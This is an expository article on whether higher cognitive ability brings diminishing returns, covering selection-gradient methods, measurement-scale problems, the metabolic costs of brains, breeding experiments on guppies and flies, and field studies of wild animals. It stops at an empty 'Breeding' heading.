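# Diminishing returns to intelligence: what animals and people show about the value of higher cognitive ability

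## What a return to intelligence is and how its shape is measured

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the hypothesis that each further step in cognitive ability brings less advantage than the step before it. The phrase comes from economics, where a standard example is that a second labourer on a small field adds less to the harvest than the first, and a tenth may add next to nothing. Similarly, a bird that solves problems slightly faster than its neighbours may benefit a lot or hardly at all, and how much it benefits may depend on how good it was to begin with. Biologists look for such gains in survival and offspring, while psychologists and economists look for them in schooling, work, income and health. Both groups need units for intelligence and for advantage before they can plot one against the other, and their choice of units can determine the shape of the curve.

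### Ability, fitness and the marginal return

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is how well an individual learns, remembers, reasons and solves problems, as measured by tests. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, break an animal's cognition into functions such as perception, learning, memory, attention and decision-making. An animal that is good at one need not be good at the others, so a bird with a superb memory for hidden seeds may be ordinary at everything else. In people, these abilities tend to go together, and someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably do well on number puzzles too. The general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that captures this overlap, and researchers have found something like it in some animals.

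An IQ score reflects a person's rank among test takers. A test publisher gives the test to a large reference sample, ranks the results, and assigns scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115.

In biology, fitness is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through survival and reproduction. Few field studies can follow animals long enough to measure this in full, so most use a fitness proxy, a measurable stand-in such as days survived or fledglings produced in one season. The difference between proxy and fitness matters for people too. Cauchoix and Chaine point out that human intelligence correlates with school achievement, job performance, health and survival, but not necessarily with the number of offspring who go on to reproduce.

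The marginal return is the increase in an outcome that comes with one more unit of ability. On a graph with ability along the bottom and the outcome up the side, it is the slope of the curve at a given point. Returns diminish where the curve gets flatter as ability rises.

### Five shapes the curve could take

When an outcome rises with intelligence in a straight line, the marginal return is constant, so going from IQ 85 to 100 raises the outcome as much as going from 130 to 145. On a concave curve, the outcome keeps rising, but each additional point adds less. The most able individuals still do best, but the largest gains come at the low end of the range.

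A threshold curve rises to some level and then goes flat or nearly flat. The popular claim that ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120 describes a curve of this kind. If it is right, people with IQs of 125 and 150 should do equally well on average. A curve that rises and then falls peaks at an intermediate level of ability, so the most intelligent should do worse than the moderately intelligent. If fitness follows such a curve, natural selection should keep a population near the peak.

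The last possibility is a convex curve, on which each step adds more than the one before. Differences among the top few per cent would then exceed those across the whole middle of the population, and a small number of people should account for a large share of the total.

People use "diminishing returns" loosely for concave, threshold and rising-then-falling curves, which have very different practical implications. On a concave curve, more ability is always worth having if gaining it requires no sacrifice. On a threshold curve, more ability adds nothing past the threshold, and on a rising-then-falling curve, it does harm past the peak.

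### The selection gradient

Biologists have a standard tool for telling some of these shapes apart. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced it in 1983, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews its first forty years. Researchers measure a trait in many individuals, record the fitness (or a proxy) of each one, and fit the equation

w = a + bz + (c/2)z²

Here w is relative fitness, an individual's fitness divided by the population's average, so 1.2 means 20% more than average. The trait, z, is measured in standard deviations from the mean, and a is a constant. The number b is the directional selection gradient, and c is the quadratic selection gradient (biologists write them as β and γ). The method also works for people, with income in place of w.

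The slope of this curve at any point is b + cz. If b is positive, higher ability goes with higher fitness near the population average, and if b is negative, it goes with lower fitness. Svensson gives 0.16 as the average gradient in the first large survey of such studies, which means 16% more relative fitness per SD of the trait. When b is positive and c is zero, the line is straight. A negative c makes the slope fall as ability increases, which is diminishing returns, and a positive c makes the slope rise.

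A negative c makes the fitted curve concave, but whether it peaks within the range of the population also depends on b. The peak is where the slope reaches zero, at z = −b/c. With b = 0.16 and c = −0.16, the peak is one SD above the mean, or IQ 115, and about a sixth of the population is above it. With the same b and c = −0.04, the peak is four SDs above the mean, where there is practically nobody, so the curve is concave but still rising for practically everyone. *Estimating the relationship between fitness and metabolic rate* explains that biologists use the terms "stabilizing" and "disruptive" selection only when b is zero, and otherwise use "concave" and "convex" selection.

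The equation also cannot represent a threshold. Fitting it to data that rise and then level off gives a negative c, and perhaps a spurious peak. A common remedy is the spline, a flexible curve that assumes no particular shape. In *Widespread disruptive selection in the wild is associated with intense resource competition*, researchers fitted splines to the data from each pond, then checked by eye whether a real peak or trough lay within the range of the animals measured.

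The factor of one half makes c equal the curvature of the fitness curve, its second derivative, averaged over the population. Ordinary statistical software estimates the whole coefficient on z², which is c/2, so the researcher has to double it to get c. Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, asked first authors who had published in the journal *Evolution* whether they had doubled it. In 25 of the 32 papers with a clear answer, the coefficient had not been doubled, so the reported curvatures were half the correct size. Doubling changes neither the sign of an estimate nor its statistical significance.

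After the correction, the 673 estimates in those papers had a median of −0.005, and the middle half ran from −0.13 to 0.084. Slightly over half were negative. These studies therefore show no general tendency in nature for returns to a trait to diminish. Stinchcombe and colleagues allow that sampling error may explain much of the pattern.

### Why the bend is harder to find than the slope

There is good reason to suspect sampling error. A researcher can estimate b by comparing individuals on the right of the graph with those on the left, but to estimate c she has to compare both ends with the middle, and a bell curve has the fewest individuals at its ends.

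Suppose half the animals in a study of 135 survive the winter. Survivors then have a relative fitness of 2 and the others of 0, so the SD of relative fitness is 1. The standard error of b is about 0.09 and that of c about 0.12. A slope of 0.16 falls just short of the usual two standard errors. A curvature would have to reach about 0.24, in either direction, to meet the same standard, and most of the estimates that Stinchcombe and colleagues collected are much smaller.

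*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 63 field studies of 62 species, most of which had fewer than 135 individuals. More than 80% of its estimates concerned the size or form of the body, and very few concerned behaviour. Simulations for *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms*, which dealt with traits that vary within an individual's life, also gave consistently lower accuracy and power for curvature than for slope. Its rule of thumb is a sample of at least 500 individuals.

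Even 500 individuals would not be enough to detect a threshold near the top of the range. Because c is an average over the whole population, a bend in a region with few individuals barely changes it. For example, a line that rises by 0.16 per SD up to IQ 120 and is flat beyond has an average curvature of only −0.026. If half the individuals survive, a study would need roughly 11,000 of them for an even chance of distinguishing that from zero. If the line went flat at IQ 130 instead, the study would need about 100,000. A report of "no significant curvature" from a few hundred individuals is therefore almost no evidence against a threshold or for a straight line.

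Neither b nor c by itself shows that ability affects fitness, since a well-fed chick may both learn faster and survive better. Svensson gives the example of the long-tailed widowbird, an African species. If long-tailed males mate more often, that could be because males in good condition grow long tails and also win mates. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut and glued tails and found that the males he had given longer ones mated more, which showed that tail length itself had an effect. Cognitive ability can't be manipulated so simply, so most of the slopes in this field remain correlations.

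### The scale problem

The units of z are a serious problem when z is intelligence, because IQ has no true zero. No score means "no intelligence", so an IQ of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. Without a true zero, neither "twice as intelligent" nor the claim that an outcome is "proportional" to intelligence has a fixed meaning.

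People disagree more about whether equal differences in IQ represent equal differences in ability. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), a test publisher's guide, says that ratios of IQ scores are not meaningful but differences are, so the ten points from 80 to 90 equal the ten from 110 to 120. Nielsen's *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* explains that for this to hold on the SAT, the American college admission test, a student who goes from 400 to 500 must have improved as much as one who goes from 600 to 700.

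The economists Bond and Lang reject the assumption. They argue that test scores only rank people, so any rescaling that keeps the order could be valid. In two American surveys of young pupils, the gap between Black and white children's scores appeared to widen over the first years of school. When Bond and Lang tried plausible rescalings, the widening reversed in one survey and became much smaller in the other.

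Bond and Lang's position seems safer for questions about shape. By convention, test-makers space IQ scores to fit a bell curve. Moving from 100 to 110 takes a person past about 25% of the population, while moving from 130 to 140 takes her past less than 2%. So if an outcome rises in a straight line with IQ, the same data plotted against percentile rank will rise steeply at the top.

The vertical axis can also be stretched. Suppose a person at IQ 100 earns $40,000 and each additional SD of IQ multiplies income by 1.2, which raises the logarithm of income by 0.18.

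| IQ | Income | Gain in money over the step | Gain in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | – | – |
| 115 | $48,000 | $8,000 | 0.18 |
| 130 | $57,600 | $9,600 | 0.18 |
| 145 | $69,120 | $11,520 | 0.18 |

When income rises by a constant percentage per step, a plot of log income is a straight line, which shows constant returns, and a plot of dollars is a convex curve, which shows increasing returns. If income instead rose by a flat $8,000 per step, the dollar plot would be straight, but the percentage gains would shrink from 20% to 17% to 14%, so the log plot would show diminishing returns. All of these descriptions are correct, so a claim about returns has to state its unit. Someone who cares about what a raise means to the person who gets it may well prefer logs, while someone who cares about how much employers pay for ability will want dollars. The same issue arises in biological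 models that make the logarithm of fitness a simple function of a trait, which are the subject of *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models*. A rising straight line in log fitness is a convex curve in fitness itself, and for a normally distributed trait its c equals b².

Fitness, on the vertical axis, has a natural unit because offspring can be counted, but ability has no comparable unit. One solution is to measure ability in units of a later outcome. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average educational attainment that pupils with that score eventually reached. After they also corrected for measurement error, the gap stayed roughly constant across the grades instead of growing. This is a sensible way to compare groups of pupils, but it can't settle the shape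 of returns to ability in education, because the scale makes average educational attainment rise in a straight line with ability by construction.

Some findings hold under any rescaling that keeps people in the same order. A curve that rises and then falls keeps its peak however the axes are stretched, and a truly flat section stays flat. Comparing two outcomes on the same test to see which levels off first also remains meaningful. But rescaling can change whether a curve is concave, straight or convex, and most claims about diminishing returns depend on that distinction.

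### Strength, shape and cost

Three questions about ability are easy to confuse: how strongly it predicts an outcome, whether an extra unit of ability makes the same difference to the outcome at every level, and how much ability one more unit of spending adds.

A correlation measures the strength of the relationship between ability and an outcome. When ability is measured in standard deviations (SDs) and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation equals the slope b divided by the SD of the outcome. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, use this relation to show that a study's chance of detecting selection on a trait depends on the correlation and the sample size, not directly on the slope. Imagine two populations of birds in which each extra SD of ability adds 16% of average fitness at every level of ability, so the return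 is the same in both and does not diminish in either. In a sheltered population, where the SD of relative fitness is 0.5, the correlation is 0.32 and ability accounts for about 10% of the variation in fitness. In the other, storms and hawks kill more or less at random and the SD of relative fitness is 2, so the correlation is 0.08 and ability accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

A weak correlation is therefore not evidence of diminishing returns. It shows that other things, such as luck and measurement error, also affect the outcome. A strong correlation does not rule out diminishing returns either. If ability were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the outcome were exactly its square root, the two would correlate at 0.98, even though each extra point of ability would add less than the one before.

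Returns to ability also differ from returns to the resources it requires. Suppose each further SD of ability adds the same amount to an outcome but takes twice as much food, money or training as the last. Returns to those resources then diminish steeply, while returns to ability stay constant. When a school gets little from an extra hour of tuition, or a species has stopped evolving a larger brain, the reason may be that more ability requires too many resources, not that it has little value. The gross return is the benefit of ability before subtracting the value of the resources it requires, and the net return is the benefit after subtracting it.

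Psychologists also speak of "Spearman's law of diminishing returns", the hypothesis that scores on different mental tests correlate less closely among people of high g than among people of low g. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed it. The hypothesis is about correlations between abilities, so confirming or refuting it would not show whether more ability brings more income or more offspring.

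### The top of the range

Claims about diminishing returns mostly concern high ability, where data are scarce. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about 23 have an IQ above 130 and one or two are above 145. Two or three unusual people can greatly change the average of a group of 23, so researchers studying high ability usually have to look for subjects in selective schools or demanding professions.

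That creates a problem called range restriction. Ability varies less within a group of fairly able people, so its correlation with any outcome shrinks even if the slope is unchanged. Suppose ability and an outcome correlate at 0.50 in the whole population and the relation is a straight line. Among people above IQ 115, the correlation is 0.25. A researcher comparing the two figures could easily conclude that ability matters half as much at the top, even though each extra point still brings the same gain. The distortion is worse if the school admits pupils on both test scores and something else, such as determination. Pupils admitted with lower scores then tend to be more determined, which flattens the slope as well as lowering the correlation.

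The tests also measure high ability poorly. Everyone who can answer every item correctly gets the same score, however much their abilities differ. Just below that ceiling, two people's scores may differ because of a single careless slip, so score differences are largely noise. This makes the slope against any outcome look flatter than it is, which can be mistaken for a threshold. A ceiling can also make the slope look too steep at the very top, because the highest score groups able people with exceptionally able ones, and the group's average outcome may jump at the last point on the graph. A study of the upper range needs a test that is still difficult for the people who take it.

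## What cognition costs and why evolution stops adding it

Natural selection acts on the benefits of cognitive ability minus its drawbacks, so the resources needed to build and run a brain help determine how much ability a species evolves.

### Energy, growth and birth

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the energy a person uses at rest. Weight for weight, it needs about 22 times as much energy as muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. In newborns the brain's share is about 60%, according to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a chapter on human enhancement. Hard thinking uses little extra energy. Bostrom and Sandberg report that a short bout of mental effort lowers blood glucose by about 5%, so an animal's brain uses most of its energy whether or not the animal has a difficult problem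 to solve.

A large brain also takes a long time to grow, and the young animal depends on others while it does. Ape mothers, who get no help, can raise only one offspring every five to eight years, according to a Medical Xpress (2011) report on research at the University of Zurich. Human birth is difficult because a pelvis suited to walking upright leaves little room for a baby's head. Babies could be born with smaller heads if their brains grew more after birth, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a longer infancy was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

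These are all costs of brain tissue, and the amount of brain tissue is only loosely related to ability. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in people as about 0.4, which means brain size explains only about 16% of the variation in ability. A species might therefore become more intelligent through better connections between its neurons, without a larger brain.

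### Why wiring gets harder

Better connections between neurons also take more energy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* attributes 80% of the human cortex's energy use to communication. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that sit further apart, so signals take longer to arrive unless the axons, the fibres that carry them, are also thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, so at that rate doubling the speed takes about four times the energy.

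Primate neurons barely grow as the brain enlarges, so doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons, while in rodents it adds only 60%. After three doublings, a primate has about eight times as many neurons and a rodent about four times as many. A rodent with 100 billion neurons, the number Scientific American gives for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Neurons can't keep shrinking, however. They fire when valves called ion channels open in their membranes, and heat alone can open a channel at random. A thick axon has enough channels for these random openings to average out. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

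Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, expects diminishing returns to further investment in the brain but doubts that there is a hard limit. His claim is about how much processing an animal gets from extra tissue and energy, not how much advantage that processing brings.

### How species pay for large brains

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, yet Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, found no significant correlation across mammals between relative brain size and relative basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at rest. If large-brained species don't use more energy overall, they must use less elsewhere in the body. The gut and liver use as much energy as the brain, and humans have a small gut for a primate of their size. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that the energy saved on the gut went to the brain, and that a richer diet,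 which is easier to digest, made the smaller gut possible.

Later tests went against both the premise and the prediction. *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* (Isler and van Schaik, 2006) used more data and better comparative methods, and found that mammals with relatively large brains do have higher metabolic rates. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared brains and other organs in 100 mammal species and found no correlation between brain size and gut size, though large-brained species did tend to have less fat. But only 23 of the species were primates, too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.4. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* therefore leaves open whether primates, and humans in particular, are a special case.

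Isler and van Schaik's broader expensive-brain hypothesis holds that a species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less on anything else, including movement, growth and reproduction. They suggest that humans did so through a combination of year-round food such as tubers and meat, efficient walking, slower growth and shared care of children. Shared care could let mothers have large-brained babies more often than apes give birth.

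The findings on metabolic rate and fat fit this hypothesis better than the original one. But it allows so many ways of meeting the brain's energy needs that it is hard to refute, since a researcher who finds no trade-off with the gut can look for one with fat or growth. Comparisons between species also can't show whether better food allowed larger brains or larger brains helped animals find better food. Breeding experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which trait to change.

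### Breeding guppies for large brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body length. They started with three populations of 75 pairs. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before dissecting the parents. In each population, offspring from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains founded one line, and offspring from the quarter with the smallest brains founded another.

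After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced fewer offspring. So the trade-off between brain and gut size, which Navarrete and colleagues did not find across mammals, appeared within one species of fish. Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*.

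A follow-up, *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found that large-brained female guppies grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and that large-brained fish did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently. But large-brained guppies survived better in enclosures with predators.

It is less clear that the experiment produced generally cleverer fish. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that larger brains had meant better learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended the claim. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) later reported that large-brained males learned a route through a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that brain size made no difference to how 96 females from the seventh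 generation learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. The lines already differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons by the fifth generation, so failed breeding does not explain the null result.

### Breeding insects for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions that favoured learning. The flies could lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they chose again with the quinine gone, and the researchers bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter before. The flies evolved better learning, but in Mery and Kawecki (2003), *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, their larvae competed less well than larvae from control populations. Larvae have no use for an adult's skill at choosing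 where to lay eggs, so this looks like a cost of simply having the ability.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived on average 15% shorter lives than controls. They also found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Breeding for learning had no effect on survival from egg to adult, speed of development or resistance to drying out.

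Learning ability can also decline when conditions change. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports such a decline in flies that adapted to poor food. The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced flies into monogamy, so the males no longer had to compete for mates. Within a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning.

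*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well: selection does not favour better learning, the population lacks the genetic variation for it, or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Guppies and fruit flies respond quickly to selective breeding, so a lack of variation is unlikely, at least in those animals.

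The size of these costs is hard to judge from laboratory experiments. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitic wasps for fast learning and found no loss of lifespan, fecundity or fat reserves. The only sign of a cost was that learning ability gradually fell back once selection stopped. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, which may have hidden costs that would appear when food is short. Laboratory experiments can also overstate costs, since a 15% shorter lifespan hardly matters for a wild fly that would have been eaten in its first week.

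### Where selection should stop

Suppose that x units of ability bring a benefit of B√x and cost cx, where c is the price of one unit (and has nothing to do with the quadratic selection gradient). One more unit adds B/(2√x) to the benefit and c to the cost. Net benefit is highest where these are equal, at

x = (B/2c)²

With B = 20 and c = 1, the best level of ability is 100 units.

| Ability | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
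|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 141 | 50 | 91 |
| 80 | 179 | 80 | 99 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 219 | 120 | 99 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

At 100 units of ability, one more unit would add about 1 to the benefit and 1 to the cost, so the gross marginal return is positive but the net marginal return is zero. An animal with 20 units too few or too many loses only about 1% of the net benefit, while an animal with no ability loses all of it. So fitness barely varies with ability near the optimum, even if ability matters a great deal.

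This makes field studies difficult. In a hypothetical population centred on 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, where fitness is proportional to net benefit, the slope is close to zero and the quadratic gradient is about −0.005. If half the animals survive, a researcher would need a sample of about 300,000 for an even chance of detecting the curvature.

A clear positive slope would not prove that the population is below its optimum either. Suppose some birds find food easily and lose only half as much for each unit of ability. Their optimum is 400 units, with a net benefit of 200. The more able birds do better across the whole population, but no bird would gain from having more ability.

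In the same example, halving the cost per unit of ability quadruples the optimal level of ability but only doubles the gross and net benefit. The factor of four depends on the assumption that benefit rises with the square root of ability. If benefit rose with the logarithm of ability, halving the cost would double the optimum, and if benefit were flat beyond a threshold that animals had already reached, the optimum would not move. An optimum can also occur without diminishing gross returns. With a benefit of Bx and a cost of cx², every unit of ability adds the same benefit, but selection still stops at x = B/2c because each unit costs more than the last.

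### Why people are not already cleverer

In response to enthusiasm for drugs that improve memory or attention, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why we aren't smarter already. Mice remember better after a seemingly simple change to receptors in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. If better memory had no drawbacks, natural populations should have evolved such changes long ago.

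Hills and Hertwig argue that increasing a trait can harm performance even on the task it serves. Their example is deciding how long to stay with one goal. If the payoff after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.6t) and switching to another goal takes five seconds, the payoff per second is (1 − e^(−0.6t))/(t + 5), which is highest when the person switches after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for ten seconds gets about a third less per second. A drug that prolongs attention should therefore help people who give up too early and harm people who already switch at the right time.

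Some experiments fit this. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines improved low performers' scores on a word-association task and reduced high performers' scores. But such patterns can arise without any drug effect, because people who score unusually low or high on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

Improving one trait may also harm another. People with a large working memory, which holds information in mind, do well on many tests but more often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with a seemingly limitless memory who had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression. Hills and Hertwig infer that once two traits are in the best balance, improving one further loses more from the other than it gains.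 They assume that both traits have diminishing returns, so their result isn't evidence for diminishing returns.

### When exceeding an evolved limit could pay

Bostrom and Sandberg use the same question to test proposed enhancements, and call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Someone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

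Conditions may have changed since the limit evolved. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and caesarean sections are available, so slightly more brain growth before birth might now do more good than harm, even if it was harmful on the savannah. In the model above, c has fallen. B may also have risen, because reading and mathematics are far more useful than they used to be. This reasoning works only if the drawback that has shrunk is the one that set the limit. The case for stimulants that reduce sleep is weaker, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, and plentiful food doesn't replace those.

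People may also want things other than fitness. Greater mathematical ability could make someone's life better even if it led her to have fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg still ask for a plausible account of how the greater ability would reduce her fitness, so that she can judge whether she minds the loss.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. Proteins working in water can't build silicon chips, and machines that run on such chips face quite different trade-offs. A useful change may also require several mutations that are harmful on their own. An engineer can make all the changes at once, but natural selection usually needs each step to be beneficial or at least harmless.

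### Objections to treating evolved traits as optimal

The last of those answers is also a reason to doubt that human cognitive ability is at an optimum. Even a beneficial mutation spreads slowly. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that one that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. With an advantage of 1%, roughly what an animal in the table gains by moving from 80 units to 100, it would still take about 23,000 years, and environments can change faster than that. Selection also weakens as a population approaches the optimum, because fitness varies little near the peak.

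Inheritance can also keep a population from the best outcome. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, everyone would be best off with one copy, but on average a quarter of the children of two parents with one copy each will inherit two. Competition can also leave a species worse off. Peacocks would probably be better off if they all had smaller tails, but a male who grew a smaller one would lose mates to his rivals. If some human abilities evolved through similar contests, they could be more developed than is good for the group.

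This reasoning can also become circular, because someone convinced that evolved traits are optimal can explain any limit by assuming a disadvantage that nobody has yet observed. The wasp experiment shows how small the observable disadvantages may be. Breeding experiments can establish that a disadvantage exists, but testing whether it balances the benefit requires measuring survival and reproduction in the wild.

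## Whether cleverer animals survive longer and breed more

Biologists measure the value of cognitive ability in the wild by testing individual animals on learning, memory or self-control and then recording how long they live or how many young they raise.

### How a field study works

Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, used banana-baited traps to catch 198 grey mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar. They gave each lemur up to four tests during a short stay at a field station. The lemurs had to slide lids open to get food, remember which arm of a maze held a reward, pull in a piece of banana on a plastic strip, and reach food inside a transparent cylinder by going round to its open end. The cylinder task tests inhibitory control, or self-control, because the animal has to resist reaching straight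 for the food.

The researchers then released the lemurs and kept trapping almost every month. They counted a lemur as dead if it went uncaught for 161 days, since 95% of the gaps between captures in earlier years had been shorter.

Lemurs that did well on one test did not tend to do well on the others, so there was no sign of a general factor. Fichtel and colleagues instead averaged each animal's scores for the 147 lemurs that had taken at least three tests. After allowing for sex, age, body mass, personality and rainfall, they found that a lemur whose average was one SD worse had about a 36% higher risk of dying at any given time, with a wide plausible range of 6% to 76%. None of the four tests clearly predicted survival by itself.

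Lemurs that explored more also lived longer, although they tended to do worse on cognitive tests. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that slow, accurate animals and fast, exploratory ones may be about equally fit. If so, lemurs can live long in several ways, and only one of them is associated with doing well on the tests.

### What 45 studies found

*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of this kind, 28 of them on birds. It included only studies that measured cognitive ability first and fitness, or a proxy for it, afterwards. It also left out studies that scored whole colonies, but a bumblebee worker rarely has offspring of her own, and her learning affects fitness mainly through her colony's success. The review therefore can't show whether colonies of fast learners do better.

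The 45 studies reported 211 relationships between a cognitive score and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant, 48 (23%) were significant and positive, and 14 (7%) were significant and negative. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If ability had no effect on fitness in any species, chance would produce about five significant positive relationships and about five significant negative ones, so 48 positive results is far more than expected. However, 43 of the 62 significant relationships had some restriction, such as holding for only one sex or depending on body mass.

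Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which would have averaged the sizes of all the effects. After reading the studies in detail, they doubted that the result would be robust, so they counted votes instead. Each relationship was one vote for a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, regardless of the size of the effect or the number of animals tested.

Vote counting can make a real effect look like no effect. Suppose ability and fitness correlated at 0.2 in every species, and every study tested 50 animals. Only about 28% of the studies would find a significant positive relationship, and the other 72% would count as votes for no effect. The actual share of non-significant results is very close to 72%, so the count does not show that ability is usually irrelevant to fitness. But a small benefit in every species can't explain all the results, because 14 were significantly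 negative and such a benefit would almost never produce a significant negative result.

It also can't explain why larger studies were less likely to report a significant relationship, since a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. Madden and colleagues suspect that small studies were easier to publish if they found something, and that some researchers searched their data until a relationship turned up in one sex or one season. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis before they run it, would help to rule this out, but none of the 45 studies was preregistered.

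Cognitive ability was more likely to be significantly related to survival than to breeding. In the review's statistical model, the chances were roughly 43% for survival and 9% for breeding, though both estimates are very uncertain. This is surprising, because the number of offspring is a more direct measure of fitness than survival is, and 70% of the relationships concerned breeding.

### Survival

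The link between ability and survival is easiest to understand in birds that store food. Mountain chickadees hide tens of thousands of food items every autumn and rely on memory to find them again (*Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*). Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024) measured the spatial memory of 227 wild chickadees and found that birds with better memories lived longer (*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*).

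Other evidence supports a causal explanation. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) report in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* that chickadees from places with harsher and milder winters differ in spatial memory and hippocampus size. These differences persist when researchers raise nestlings from different places under the same conditions, so they are probably genetic. Memory also predicts lifespan particularly well at high elevations, where winters are worse. Good memory therefore seems to help more where forgetting a food store is more dangerous. *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting* found no difference in spatial memory between great tits from high and low elevations. Great tits do not store food.

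Good memory may also help male chickadees reproduce. *Male chickadees with better spatial cognition sire more extra-pair young* reports that males with better spatial memory father more chicks in other males' nests. Reviewers pointed out that the researchers could not identify the father of every such chick and had no data on whether the chicks survived.

The results for African striped mice are less consistent. These mice live in a South African semi-desert and have to survive a dry summer before they can breed. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice and counted the days each survived between January and mid-July. Mice that were better at pushing open a door to escape from a box lived longer, and so did mice that needed fewer attempts to get round a transparent barrier. Males also lived longer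 if they were good at reversal learning, which means adapting when the rewarded choice switches. But mice that opened more lids to get food died sooner. A general score combining all the tests had no significant relationship with survival.

Rochais and colleagues conclude that selection acts on specific abilities in these mice, not on general intelligence. They suggest that the lid task may have picked out bold or hungry animals that take more risks. The abilities that help a mouse survive may also depend on its sex. An earlier study of the species linked females' survival to quick attention to predators and males' survival to spatial memory. Males travel further to find new territories.

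These findings are fragile, however. Rochais and colleagues tested 24 relationships between the tasks and survival, including interactions with sex, age and body mass. Four were narrowly significant, where about one would be expected by chance. The barrier result comes from only 31 mice. In the escape box, 122 of the 135 mice got the best possible score, so that result compares 13 slow mice with all the others.

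Pheasants are a clearer exception to the idea that cleverer animals live longer. Sol and colleagues describe a study that tested chicks in captivity and then released them. Chicks that were slower at reversal learning survived better, but they may still have been good learners. Sol and colleagues suggest that a bird that quickly forms strong associations may find them harder to undo, so it would score poorly on reversal because it learned well at first. Great tits provide some support for this, since the birds that remembered locations more accurately had more trouble when old memories interfered with new ones.

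### Breeding

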